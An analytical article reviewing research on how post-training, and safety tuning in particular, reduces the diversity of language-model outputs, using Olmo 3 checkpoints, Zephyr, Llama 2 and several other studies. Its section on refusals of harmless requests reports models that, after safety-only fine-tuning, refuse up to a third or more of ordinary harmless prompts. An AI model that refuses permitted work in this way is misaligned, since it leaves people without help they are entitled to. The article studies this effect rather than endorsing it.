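Olmo 3 has a public checkpoint from each stage of post-training, so anyone can measure where the model's diversity fell. Karouzos and colleagues did this for the 7-billion-parameter version and found that post-training removed about two thirds of the base model's diversity in total. Most of the training data had no safety aim, but the study had no control model trained without the safety examples, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from safety tuning. Studies of other models suggest that general fine-tuning can cause a large loss even without safety tuning.

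### The Olmo 3 stages

The study covers 13 checkpoints. One is the base model. Three come from the Think branch and three from the Instruct branch, taken after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The other six are RL-Zero models, which the developers trained from the base model with reinforcement learning alone. Each model gave 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, maths, stories and questions about contested values. Most tasks had 500 prompts.

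The table gives the change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's score, averaged over the tasks.

| Branch | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The average distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct. By the Vendi score, 16 responses contained about 3.4 distinct answers before post-training and 1.8 after.

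The Instruct row shows the loss after two rounds of SFT, because the developers started that branch from the Think SFT checkpoint rather than the base model. That checkpoint had already lost 62% of the base model's diversity. The second round, on different data, reduced the loss to 38%, so a further round of general fine-tuning can make a model more varied.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the sources of the training data. Two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, generated the responses in the Think data. The Instruct data has no reasoning traces and draws on more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. This explanation is plausible, but the two datasets differ in several other ways, and no experiment varied only the number of sources.

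Some of the recovered diversity was also variety among poor answers. On CNN/DailyMail, a set of news articles to summarize, a judge model preferred the Think SFT checkpoint's summaries to the reference summaries 97% of the time, compared with 20% for the Instruct SFT checkpoint. DPO then raised the Instruct win rate to 95% and cut embedding distance from 0.22 to 0.08, so much of that drop in distance probably came from removing bad summaries. But on TL;DR, a set of forum posts, DPO cut the distance from 0.27 to 0.20 while the win rate fell from 72% to 70%.

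DPO removed less diversity from Think than from Instruct, partly because Think had less left by then. But the loss was also smaller in proportion, at about a tenth of Think's remaining diversity compared with over a third of Instruct's.

The averages hide large differences between tasks, as these six show.

| Task | Think after SFT | Think final | Instruct after SFT | Instruct after DPO | Instruct final |
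|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum (news summaries) | 20% | 20% | 63% | 18% | 18% |
| MATH-Algebra | 37% | 42% | 90% | 49% | 39% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 35% | 30% | 61% | 82% | 45% |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 44% | 46% | 53% | 38% | 35% |
| WritingPrompts (stories) | 44% | 37% | 51% | 42% | 37% |
| PRISM (contested values) | 25% | 22% | 35% | 24% | 22% |

*Embedding distance as a share of the base model's.*

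On the summaries and algebra, the second round of SFT restored a lot of diversity and DPO removed it again. On stories and contested values, the first round of SFT had removed most of the diversity and the second restored little, so DPO had much less to remove. The first round therefore caused most of the loss in both branches on these prompts, which matter most for spillover. Overlap between the test prompts and the training data probably didn't cause this loss, since Karouzos and colleagues found almost no overlap for stories or PRISM.

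#### Why RL-Zero kept so much

Most of the RL-Zero models had learned little. Their accuracy on GSM8K ranged from 50% to 61%, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A model that has barely changed will keep most of its diversity, so the 93% diversity figure for RL-Zero doesn't show that reinforcement learning is harmless.

The exceptions gave mixed results. One RL-Zero model, trained for longer on code, raised its accuracy on HumanEval from 1.6% to 66.5%, and its overall embedding distance stayed slightly above the base model's. But its correct programs were about as narrow as those of Think, which went through all three stages. Measured with a code encoder, the distance among correct programs was 0.124 for the RL-Zero model, 0.126 for Think and 0.168 for the base model. On IFEval, the RL-Zero model rewarded for obeying formatting instructions raised its accuracy from 45%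 to 60%, and its correct responses became slightly more varied (0.37, up from 0.33). Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't have to narrow a model, though its effect seems to depend heavily on what it rewards.

All of these results come from one model family at one size. The study did only one training run for most combinations of method and data, so differences of a few percentage points could be due to chance.

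### How much safety data the stages contain

The developers' report, *Olmo 3*, lists the sources of its training prompts. Three safety datasets (CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak) supplied 89,642 of the 2,268,468 prompts in the 7-billion-parameter Think model's SFT data, or about 4%, and 11,881 of the 200,000 in its DPO data, or about 6%. The reinforcement learning data has no safety category, but it may contain a few safety prompts, because 7,129 of its prompts came from the SFT data of Tulu 3, which included some.

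The Instruct branch's SFT dataset also contained safety prompts, so *How I Aligned Your Model* had to filter it before using it as general data. The developers took most of the Think DPO prompts, including the safety prompts, from this dataset. The Instruct branch also inherited the effects of the Think safety examples because it started from the Think SFT checkpoint.

For every prompt in the Think DPO data, the preferred response came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, to contrast strong reasoning with weak reasoning. Nobody appears to have chosen the responses for their safety. On a harmful request, this pairing favors a refusal only if the larger model refused and the smaller one didn't.

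Safety data made up 4% of the examples, but its uniform refusals could have reduced diversity more than that share suggests, or hardly at all on prompts unrelated to harm. The results across tasks favour the second possibility. At SFT, Think lost 80% of its diversity on news summaries and 64% on school maths, where a refusal would make no sense. A broad change in how the model writes, caused by the general data, explains these losses better than the safety data does.

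Safety and diversity can rise together. Reinforcement learning raised the Think model's score on the developers' safety tests from 67.7 to 70.7, and its diversity also rose slightly. In the 32-billion-parameter version, more training on the same reinforcement learning data raised the safety score from 68.8 to 83.6. A model can evidently become safer on these tests without training on more data labelled as safety data, so a checkpoint's safety score does not reliably indicate how much safety tuning it has had.

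*Olmo 3* also describes an experiment close to the one an audit needs. While choosing the SFT mixture, the developers trained a model on 100,000 reasoning examples, then trained others on the same examples plus up to 100,000 from one further category. These categories included safety data, multilingual data, and ordinary conversations. The last two could serve as rough placebos, although nobody matched them to the safety data in length or uniformity. The developers compared the models' scores on nine benchmarks but did not report output diversity. Sampling these models repeatedly on harmless prompts would give a first estimate of how Olmo's own safety data affects output diversity.

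### Evidence from other models

In earlier experiments, preference training reduced diversity even when it had no safety aim. Robert Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, studied models trained to summarize forum posts and to follow instructions. They found that RLHF produced less varied output than SFT, both in repeated samples on one prompt and across prompts. The summarization result is especially hard to attribute to safety training, because people choosing the better of two summaries judge quality rather than harm. The models are old, and the comparison starts after SFT, so it doesn't measure any diversity lost during SFT itself.

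Later studies disagreed about which stage was responsible. According to Karouzos and colleagues, O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) traced the loss in creative tasks to the reward step, another group traced the loss in storytelling to DPO, and a third traced the loss in reasoning to SFT. The Olmo 3 results suggest that all three could be right about their own models, because the stage with the biggest drop depends on the data and on how much diversity the previous stage left. A finding about the reward step is evidence about safety tuning only if the researchers also report what the rewards were for.

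#### Random numbers, games and poems

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, tested models on tasks where being predictable hurts performance. They compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four tuned versions. Three were trained with the Tulu 3 recipe and taken after SFT, after DPO, and after the full recipe, which adds reinforcement learning. The fourth was Meta's own chat model, Llama-Instruct.

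The first task was to give a random whole number from 0 to 10, and the researchers collected 1,500 answers from each model. The tuned models' answers were at least about ten times as far from an even spread as the base model's. All the tuned models favoured 7, and Llama-Instruct gave it most of the time. The base model also gave 7 more often than any other number, but by a much smaller margin, so fine-tuning seems to have strengthened a tendency from pretraining.

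When the researchers asked for ten numbers in a row, some tuned models at 70 billion parameters used the numbers more evenly than the base model did, but they did so by avoiding repeats. Ten random draws from eleven numbers most often contain three repeats. The base model's sequences also most often contained three, while every tuned model most often produced none. Counting only how often each number appeared would therefore wrongly suggest that fine-tuning had improved the model's randomness.

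The second set of tasks consisted of games in which the best strategy is to be unpredictable. In each round of rock paper scissors, the opponent could see the model's probability for each move and played the move that beats the most likely one. In hide and seek, the opponent searched the most likely hiding place. The scores for the models with 70 billion parameters are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

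| Model | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 71 |
| Base | −15 | 51 |
| Tulu after SFT | −21 | 6 |
| Tulu after DPO | −34 | −30 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −34 | −34 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50 | −38 |

SFT reduced diversity more than DPO did in hide and seek, but DPO reduced it more in rock paper scissors. The final stage of the Tulu recipe caused little further loss in either game.

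Both the Tulu and Llama recipes included safety training, and West and Potts did not measure its effect separately. Learning to refuse harmful requests seems unlikely to make a model play rock more predictably, but no control rules it out. They also prompted each model in its own format, so part of the gap may come from chat templates.

In the last task, the models wrote four-line poems on everyday topics such as coffee. People compared pairs of poems by the base model, the full Tulu model and Llama-Instruct, judging originality, pleasantness and overall preference in separate comparisons. The base model wrote the poem judged most original on all four topics, but never the one judged most pleasant. Preference rankings correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but not with originality (−0.08), which may help explain the narrowing, since developers train models on preferences. The test was small,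 with 15 poems per topic.

#### The Zephyr chain

Zephyr is a chat model built from Mistral's 7-billion-parameter base model by SFT and then DPO. Its developers trained it to be helpful and did not try to make it safe, so it is useful for measuring the diversity loss from general fine-tuning. Its data may contain some refusals, because other chat models wrote many of the responses.

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) sampled ten answers per question from each model, using questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. It grouped answers into clusters by how many pairs of adjacent words they shared. Its main measure, the proportion of questions on which all ten answers fell into one cluster, was 0.0% for Zephyr's base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO.

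In this chain, DPO reduced diversity more than SFT did, but SFT reduced it too, so the data don't support Liu's conclusion that DPO causes the collapse and SFT does not. The share of questions with total collapse rose after SFT, and that measure misses partial losses, such as a question going from nine clusters to two. Next-token entropy also fell at both stages, from 1.18 to 1.06 after SFT and to 0.78 after DPO.

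The size of the effect varied widely between recipes. Tulu 3, which includes safety data, reached 0.5% after its preference and reinforcement learning stages. The chat version of Qwen3-14B reached 28.5%, compared with 1.0% for its base model. On this measure, a recipe with safety data can therefore produce less collapse overall than one without a safety aim. The two recipes start from different base models, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of safety data.

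The measure also depends on how the auditor groups the answers. For one tuned model, all ten answers fell into a single cluster on 40% of questions when Liu grouped them by shared words and on 79% when Liu used embeddings.

### Why ordinary training narrows outputs

Four processes could produce these losses, and none of them requires data about harm.

#### Copying a few sources

SFT minimizes cross-entropy, the average of −log π(y | x) over the training responses, where π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to response y given prompt x. This loss is lowest when the model reproduces the distribution of the training responses, so SFT does not inherently favor narrow outputs. It moves the model towards the variety in the data. For example, if the base model can open a story in ten ways and the training data uses three, a model that minimizes the loss will use only those three.

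Training on many responses to each prompt does little to preserve diversity if they all come from one model. In the Think data, many maths problems appear 16 times with 16 different solutions, all generated by QwQ-32B. Karouzos and colleagues recommend using more teacher models, which fits their results. SFT can raise or lower a model's diversity to match its training data, which can also explain why the second round of training in the Instruct branch restored some diversity.

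#### Losing rare answers

A rare but acceptable answer may be missing from the training data by chance. If a teacher gives an answer 1% of the time, it has an 85% chance of not appearing in 16 samples.

The model then learns to avoid it, because probabilities have to add up to 1. A language model computes a raw score for each possible next token and converts the scores to probabilities. One training step on token y changes these scores in proportion to

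1 − π(y) for the token y, and −π(k) for every other token k

Fine-tuning slightly lowers the probability of each token that does not appear in the training example. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so other examples can counteract this, and a missing answer doesn't necessarily disappear. But if one model's output becomes the next model's training data, the losses can build up. Karouzos and colleagues cite work by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues in which repeated training on generated text gradually removed rare content. The Think model's teachers had already been post-trained, so it could not learn from them any answers they had stopped giving. Nobody has tracked which of the base model's answers vanished, so it is unknown how much this contributed to the loss in Olmo 3.

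#### Magnifying small preferences

At the optimum described earlier for preference tuning with a KL penalty, which DPO also aims for, each response's probability is proportional to its original probability times exp(r / β). If π_ref is the reference model, meaning the model before preference tuning, then for two answers a and b:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [ π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) ] · exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β )

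Suppose the reference model gives two acceptable answers equally often, and 60% of annotators prefer the first. An InstructGPT-style reward model would give the first answer a reward that is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. With β = 1, the optimal policy gives the answers 60% and 40% of the time, matching the annotators' split. With β = 0.1, it gives the first answer 98% of the time and the second only 2%, even though 40% of annotators preferred the second.

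If two answers earn the same reward, the formula leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. Giving every correct maths solution the same reward would therefore not favour one correct method over another. But the Olmo 3 developers dropped the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, which removed this protection. Without the penalty, a model that always uses one correct method scores as well as a model that uses ten, and training may end at either. On GSM8K, reinforcement learning reduced the Instruct model's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's diversity, while Think, which had little diversity left, lost almost none.

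Karouzos and colleagues offer a related explanation for why DPO had so little effect on Think. In their account, both responses in a pair were already close to the collapsed model's usual answer, so the training signal was weak. They did not test this. The pairs came from two Qwen models of very different sizes, not from Olmo, so there's no obvious reason for the responses to be close to Olmo's usual answer.

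#### Preferring the typical

Annotators may also favour typical text over equally good but unusual text. Suppose the reward is quality plus a small bonus for being typical, α · log π_ref(y | x), where α is the strength of the bias. If the acceptable answers are equally good, the optimum becomes proportional to

π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β)

This has the same form as lowering the sampling temperature. If the reference model splits 70–30 between two answers and α equals β, the exponent is 2 and the split becomes 84–16. Common answers become more common on every prompt where the bias applies.

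The poem contests are consistent with a bias towards the conventional, but they measured how pleasant the poems were, and pleasant poems are not necessarily typical. Such a bias would still explain why preference tuning reduces the diversity of harmless creative writing, where annotators have nothing to object to.

Narrowing of this kind might be easier to reverse than the loss of rare answers, since a model can still produce an answer that it no longer gives by default. Liu cites a prompting method called Verbalized Sampling that recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity without retraining. In experiments on cultural values, Dierking and colleagues similarly found that models' default answers collapsed before their ability to take a requested view did.

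### How much of the loss is benign

Lake and colleagues suggest that much of the diversity loss does users no harm, because fine-tuning removes errors and makes single answers cover more ground.

The correct-only results test the claim about errors. The table compares the Olmo 3 base model with the final Instruct model, using embedding distance over all responses and over correct responses alone. The last column is the drop among correct responses divided by the drop among all responses.

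| Task | All responses | Correct only | Share of the drop that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH-Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

These shares come from the study's table of scores and don't quite match its text, where Karouzos and colleagues give 83.4% for IFEval, 57–64% for the maths tasks, 38% for MBPP and under 10% for HumanEval. The difference matters only for MBPP. The final Think model's scores also give about 65% for MBPP, so the 38% may be the share due to errors, with the labels reversed. If so, on five of the six tasks most of the drop remains after filtering, and the case for calling the loss benign is weaker than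 Karouzos and colleagues suggest.

On IFEval, the filter checks only whether a response follows the formatting instructions, so a rambling or irrelevant response can pass. The base model probably produces more of these, and if so, 91% overstates the loss of good answers. The base model's correct maths solutions may also vary partly because of clumsy wording rather than different methods. The HumanEval baseline is also unreliable, for the reasons given earlier.

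Even so, the variety among correct answers was useful. A common way to improve accuracy is to sample a model 16 times and take the most frequent answer. On GSM8K, this voting raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but Think's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. Think had little room to improve, so a fairer comparison is between an RL-Zero model and Think with its reasoning suppressed, which both solved about 49% of the MATH-Algebra problems. The RL-Zero model had about twice the diversity among correct solutions and gained 15 points from voting, compared with 7 for Think. The two models also differ in other ways, but we would expect this result if the less diverse model kept repeating the same mistakes.

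Lake and colleagues' other claim, that each tuned answer combines the content of many base answers, is harder to test. Maths and code problems aren't suitable, because a good solution doesn't need to include the alternatives. The claim applies best to questions such as those in PRISM, where embedding distance fell from 0.41 to 0.09 in both finished models. Sixteen balanced answers that all cover the same five views would have an embedding distance close to zero, but so would sixteen answers that all present the same single view. To tell these cases apart, an auditor could list the distinct points in the 16 base responses and count how many appear in at least one of the 16 tuned responses. If nearly all of them do, the model has only reorganized its content.

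Neither defence applies well to fiction, because a story has no wrong answer to filter out and can't contain the plots of fifteen others. A judge model preferred stories from both Think and Instruct to the base model's about 97% of the time, but the tuned models' stories were also far less varied, as the Vendi scores showed earlier. Some of the base model's variety was surely bad writing, but results from the Instruct SFT checkpoint suggest that better quality doesn't fully explain the rest of the loss. That checkpoint already won 93% of its comparisons with the base model while keeping about half of the base model's embedding distance. Later stages raised the win rate by four points and cut the distance by a further quarter.

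## How much more diversity safety tuning removes

General fine-tuning can make a model's output much less diverse, even without any safety aim. It is harder to say how much more diversity safety tuning removes, because most published comparisons change several kinds of training at once. The evidence that isolates safety tuning mostly concerns harmful prompts, where developers want consistent answers, or refusals of harmless prompts. There is very little evidence on whether safety tuning makes answers to ordinary requests less varied.

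### What the cited studies trained on

Some recent papers treat the link between safety tuning and reduced diversity as settled. Dhingra writes that the loss of variety in creative work is "widely attributed to alignment and post-training procedures driven by safety objectives" and cites three studies.

As described here, none of the following three studies isolates the effect of safety tuning on diversity. Robert Kirk and colleagues studied RLHF in models trained to summarize forum posts and follow general instructions. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) reuse that study's test sets in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* and class none of them as harmful. Moon and colleagues (2025) found that the variety contributed by each additional essay shrank faster for essays by language models than for essays by people. That comparison can't separate the effects of safety tuning, general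 fine-tuning and pretraining. Padmakumar and He (2024) found that essays people wrote with help from aligned models were less varied than those written with help from base models, a difference that reflects all the training between the two kinds of model.

Dhingra may be using "safety" more broadly. The paper's safety category includes following professional standards and giving reproducible, brand-aligned answers, and it lists supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization as ways to achieve these aims. If nearly all post-training counts as safety training, attributing the diversity loss to safety training is close to true by definition. But then a developer can't use that claim to predict whether training a model to refuse fewer burglary questions would make its stories more varied.

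Dhingra also cites Mire and colleagues (2025), who found that reward models trained for safety penalize dialects such as African American English. That penalty could plausibly narrow a model's writing on any topic, including topics unrelated to safety. A reward model trained only on helpfulness would serve as a control. If it penalizes the same dialects, safety training isn't the cause.

*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) makes a milder version of the claim. It argues that models first become more uniform by amplifying the dominant patterns in their pretraining data, and that developers then homogenize other behaviour by accident when they push models towards behaviour they consider safe and desirable. The evidence for this second step includes a finding that aligned models have less conceptual diversity than their base versions, but this again compares models that differ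 in much more than safety tuning. Rios-Sialer also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for love stories about a nurse and found that the nurse was by default a woman in a heterosexual relationship. This experiment used only the finished model, so it can't show which stage of training produced the default.

### Llama 2 before and after chat training

*Creativity Has Left the Chat* (Mohammadi, 2024) compared the 7-billion-parameter base and chat versions of Llama 2 and attributed the difference between them to RLHF, which it describes as a way to reduce bias and toxicity.

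| | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of 200 continuations of "Grace Hopper was" | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Average next-token entropy in a story about a startup's CEO | 1.48 bits | 0.96 bits |
| Personality types among 100 invented customers | 16 | 6 |
| Ages of those customers | under 10 to nearly 70 | 28 to 35 |
| Average length of their product reviews | 109 characters | 457 characters |

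According to Mohammadi, the chat model went through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning that combined the scores of two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The rise from 0.16 to 0.35 could therefore come from helpfulness training, safety training, or both. To find out, someone would have to repeat the chat training without the safety reward model and without any safety examples in the supervised stage.

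Mohammadi's explanation of the diversity loss doesn't depend on safety either. Mohammadi argues that reinforcement learning magnifies differences in reward, and gives the example of a choice between two harmless names for a chatbot.

The similarity score measures wording more than meaning, because it compares texts by the words they contain and gives more weight to words that are rare across the sample. It also comes from a single prompt. Lake and colleagues' test with example answers suggests that some of the gap may reflect an assistant's usual way of describing a famous person.

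For the Grace Hopper and startup prompts, both models continued the same plain text, so a chat template can't explain the difference. Many comparisons of this kind lack this control. The results for the invented customers are less reliable evidence because Mohammadi formatted that prompt with a chat template.

### Uniform refusals of harmful requests

The effect of safety tuning is clearer on harmful prompts. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave two chat models 1,000 normal and 1,000 harmful instructions from the same dataset, BeaverTails, and counted how often responses began with the same five words. The most common opening appeared in about 1% of responses to normal instructions and over 20% of responses to harmful ones. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was the more repetitive model, and half of its responses to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide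 information". Self-BLEU, which measures overlap in wording, was also much higher for the harmful set.

These figures describe diversity across prompts, not how much the answers would vary if someone sent the same harmful request sixteen times. The experiment also has no control model. Zhang and colleagues argue that the repetition must come from safety behaviour because the harmful and normal instructions came from one dataset, but the two sets still ask for different things. They also cite work showing that base models sometimes refuse. Even so, it is hard to think of anything other than refusal training that would make a model open half its replies with the same phrase.

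This sameness is intended, but it can distort an audit that pools harmful and harmless prompts. Suppose 10% of an auditor's prompts are harmful and half the replies to them share an opening. That opening accounts for 5% of all replies, about five times the share of the most common opening on normal requests. The auditor might report this loss of diversity as a general effect of safety tuning, even though replies to the other 90% of prompts hadn't changed.

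### What fixed refusals teach a model

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a model learns a refusal the same way it learns any other repeated sentence. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on a mix of harmful and harmless instructions and varied only the replies to the harmful ones. These replies were either always the same refusal, always the same unrelated but fluent sentence, or safe replies written for each request. They then measured how closely the model's output matched the training replies using ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in order.

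The model learned the refusal and the unrelated sentence equally fast, reproducing either one almost perfectly within about 100 steps, even for harmful instructions it had never seen. It never matched the request-specific replies closely, which is unsurprising because there are many good ways to write a specific reply. The similarity between the results for the refusal and the unrelated sentence is more informative.

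A second test measured how strongly each kind of reply would change the model's weights in training. The researchers computed the gradient for the model's output layer on four harmful prompts, without updating the model. A gradient gives the direction in which a training step would move the weights, and its norm measures how strongly. A cosine of 1 between two gradients means they point the same way, and 0 means their directions are unrelated.

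| Training reply | Loss | Gradient norm | Cosine with fixed refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 58.56 | 1.00 |
| Unrelated fixed sentence | 7.09 | 54.37 | 0.30 |
| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 4.30 | 26.22 | 0.23 |
| Reply written for the request | 1.23 | 7.34 | −0.05 |

If the loss is averaged per token, as is usual, the original model gave each token of the fixed refusal a typical probability of about 0.1%, compared with 29% for tokens in the request-specific replies. The fixed refusal and the unrelated sentence were about equally unlikely and pushed about equally hard, partly in the same direction. The test used only four prompts and one layer, and the researchers caution that it can't separate the effects of a reply's length, its fit to the prompt and its probability under the original model.

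#### Consequences for placebo data

These results support including a placebo arm. If the safety data consists of stock refusals, much of its effect on the weights may come from repeating an improbable sentence. A control that only replaces the refusals with ordinary instruction examples wouldn't reproduce that repetition, so the effect of repetition would be attributed to safety.

Pairing harmful prompts with a fixed, unrelated sentence tests whether the wording of the refusal matters, but it is only a partial placebo. The model in this experiment still learned to detect harmful requests and withhold help, which is most of what safety tuning tries to achieve. To remove the safety content altogether, an auditor has to attach the fixed sentence to harmless requests, like the language-identification questions suggested earlier.

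An auditor could also use the gradient test to check a placebo before spending money on training. The auditor would compute the starting loss and gradient norm for the safety replies and the placebo replies, then revise the placebo until the values are close. A stock polite reply to which the model already assigns high probability would be a poor match for an improbable refusal, even if both had the same number of words.

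Safety data can be varied, in which case the placebo should be varied too. In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained models on 9,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions. Some models learned refusals from a fixed list, while others learned replies that explained why the request was harmful. The explanatory replies averaged 117 words, and only 0.2% started with a conventional refusal. For Llama-3-8B, a judge model rated 35% of replies to a set of harmful requests as harmful after training on explanations, compared with 42% after training on fixed refusals. For Mistral-7B, the rates were 11% and 24%.

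None of the models was especially safe, but those trained on varied replies were safer than those trained on stock refusals. Varied replies are therefore a fairly good alternative to removing the safety data if a developer finds that uniform refusals reduce diversity. The study doesn't show whether they would help diversity on harmless prompts. The models' responses to those prompts matched reference answers about equally well, but a model that repeats one good answer can score as well on that test as a model that gives ten different ones.

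### Changes in the first few words

Work on refusals also suggests looking for an effect at the start of a response. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety-aligned models differ from their base models mostly in the first few tokens. That fits the repeated openings in the BeaverTails responses.

A change to only the opening of a response can affect everything after it, because each token depends on the earlier ones. Suppose a base model begins its stories in four equally likely ways, each leading to a different kind of plot. The choice of beginning contributes 2 bits of entropy. If training leaves only one beginning and changes nothing else, a 200-token story loses those 2 bits, or 0.01 bits per token. Next-token entropy averaged over the whole story would barely change, although three of the four kinds of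 plot had disappeared. Reporting entropy separately for the first ten or twenty tokens would reveal the loss.

An auditor could also give both tuned models the first few words of the same base-model response and let them write the rest. If the two models differ in diversity when they write their own openings but not when they share one, the safety data has mainly changed how responses begin. The test may fail if a model returns to its usual text despite the shared opening. Mohammadi took one of the Llama 2 chat model's standard descriptions of Grace Hopper and changed the end of an early passage from "was" to "was not". After a few improbable words, the model returned to one of its standard descriptions.

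Safety tuning can also affect responses to harmless requests, because a model can learn to change its opening words on harmful requests and then do the same on harmless ones that look similar. The first-token finding does not rule this out.

### Refusals of harmless requests

The best causal evidence of spillover comes from Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*. They gave more safety training to two Llama chat models that had already had some. For each of 5,000 disguised harmful requests, they sampled 64 responses and had three judge models vote on which were harmful. They kept only the requests that got both harmful and safe responses, which left 2,388 for the 8-billion-parameter model. They then trained each model on its own safe responses to the hardest half of these requests.

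The control model was trained on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts, again with answers from the starting model. A mixed version alternated the safety examples with harmless prompts that looked like disguised attacks, each paired with an answer that wasn't a refusal. The mixed version trained for longer, so a second control was trained for the same length.

| Further training | Successful attacks, 8B | Attack-like harmless prompts refused, 8B | Ordinary harmless prompts refused, 8B | Ordinary harmless prompts refused, 3B |
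|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% | 5.1% |
| Ordinary harmless data | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% | 4.1% |
| Safety data only | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% | 55.1% |
| Safety data mixed with harmless data | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% | 19.0% |
| Ordinary harmless data, matched to the mixed version | 13.6% | 30.5% | 5.5% | 3.9% |

Safety-only training made the larger model refuse almost a third of ordinary harmless prompts, while the control barely changed, so the extra refusals came from the safety data rather than from fine-tuning in general. The control matters more for the attack-like prompts, where training on ordinary harmless data alone raised refusals by 10 percentage points that would otherwise have been attributed to safety training.

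Mixing in harmless examples cut refusals of ordinary prompts by more than half. The 8-billion-parameter model still refused 9 percentage points more of these prompts than its matched control, and the smaller model 15 points more. The choice of safety examples also affected the results. When Gupta and colleagues used a random half of the requests instead of the hardest half, the larger model trained on the mix refused 30.0% of the attack-like prompts, about the same as its control, but 16.7% of the ordinary ones. Attacks also succeeded more often, 7.9% of the time.

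Half of the examples in the mixed version were safety examples, compared with 4% in the Olmo 3 reasoning model's supervised data. The safety examples were also deliberately difficult, and the models had already learned to refuse harmful requests. These rates show that safety data can cause heavy spillover, but they are a poor estimate of the spillover from a normal recipe.

Janiak and colleagues found much less spillover with a similar proportion of safety data. They trained LLaMA-7B, an older model, in several ways on a mix of 9,686 general preference examples and 10,796 safety ones. On one set of ordinary instructions, the model falsely refused 1.2% before preference tuning and 1.4% after DPO. The largest rise on ordinary prompts was on a different set, where false refusals went from 1.4% to 5.2% after RLHF with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for this purpose.

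The researchers had to tune the PPO training to get this result. False refusals rose steeply when the model moved too far from its starting point, so they chose a KL penalty that kept the divergence below 6. Spillover therefore depends on how far training moves the model as well as on the amount of safety data. The refusal counts also depend on the judge. The main judge model's false-refusal labels matched GPT-4o's about 99% of the time, but matched those of the smaller GPT-4o-mini only about half the time.

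### Harmless requests that still get an answer

A refusal rate doesn't measure whether the remaining answers have become more alike. A model could answer every story request but write the same cautious ending each time, or it could refuse a third of the requests and write stories as varied as before safety tuning for the rest. Gupta and colleagues can't distinguish these cases because they generated one response per prompt, always choosing the most probable token.

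Quality scores also don't show how much diversity safety tuning removes. Bianchi and colleagues found that, on ordinary instructions, a reward model gave slightly higher scores to answers from the model without safety tuning. The safety-tuned model may have added warnings or used a more cautious tone, which could make its answers more alike, but quality could also fall slightly without any change in diversity.

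Janiak and colleagues come closest to measuring how much extra diversity safety tuning removes. They sampled 16 responses per prompt from each model at temperature 1.0, using four sets of harmless prompts. Besides PPO and DPO, they tested KTO, which learns from individual responses marked good or bad, and ORPO, which adds a preference term to the ordinary supervised loss. The table shows each model's diversity measured with embeddings, where higher means more varied, and the share of harmful requests it answered in one safety test.

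| Training | AlpacaFarm | AlpacaEval | Sequential instructions | TL;DR summaries | Average | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.258 | 0.288 | 0.211 | 0.370 | 0.282 | 91% |
| PPO | 0.264 | 0.302 | 0.209 | 0.340 | 0.279 | 2% |
| DPO | 0.246 | 0.261 | 0.188 | 0.362 | 0.264 | 2% |
| KTO | 0.216 | 0.195 | 0.202 | 0.346 | 0.240 | 34% |
| ORPO | 0.260 | 0.308 | 0.212 | 0.375 | 0.289 | 46% |

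PPO made the model far safer on this test and reduced its average diversity by only 1%. DPO had a similar effect on safety and reduced diversity by 6%. KTO reduced diversity by 15% but left the model answering a third of the harmful requests. The safest models were not the least varied, which suggests that the safety data may not be the main cause of narrowing. But four methods are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in other ways that affect diversity.

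The paper describes a general loss of diversity after every method except ORPO, but the scores for PPO went up on two of the four prompt sets. The combined diversity score hides even the clearer losses. For DPO on AlpacaFarm, the embedding measure fell from 0.258 to 0.246 while EAD, the length-adjusted measure of vocabulary, rose from 0.680 to 0.702. The combined score rose from 0.469 to 0.474. (The paper describes it as an average of three measures, but these figures match an average of the embedding measure and EAD alone.)

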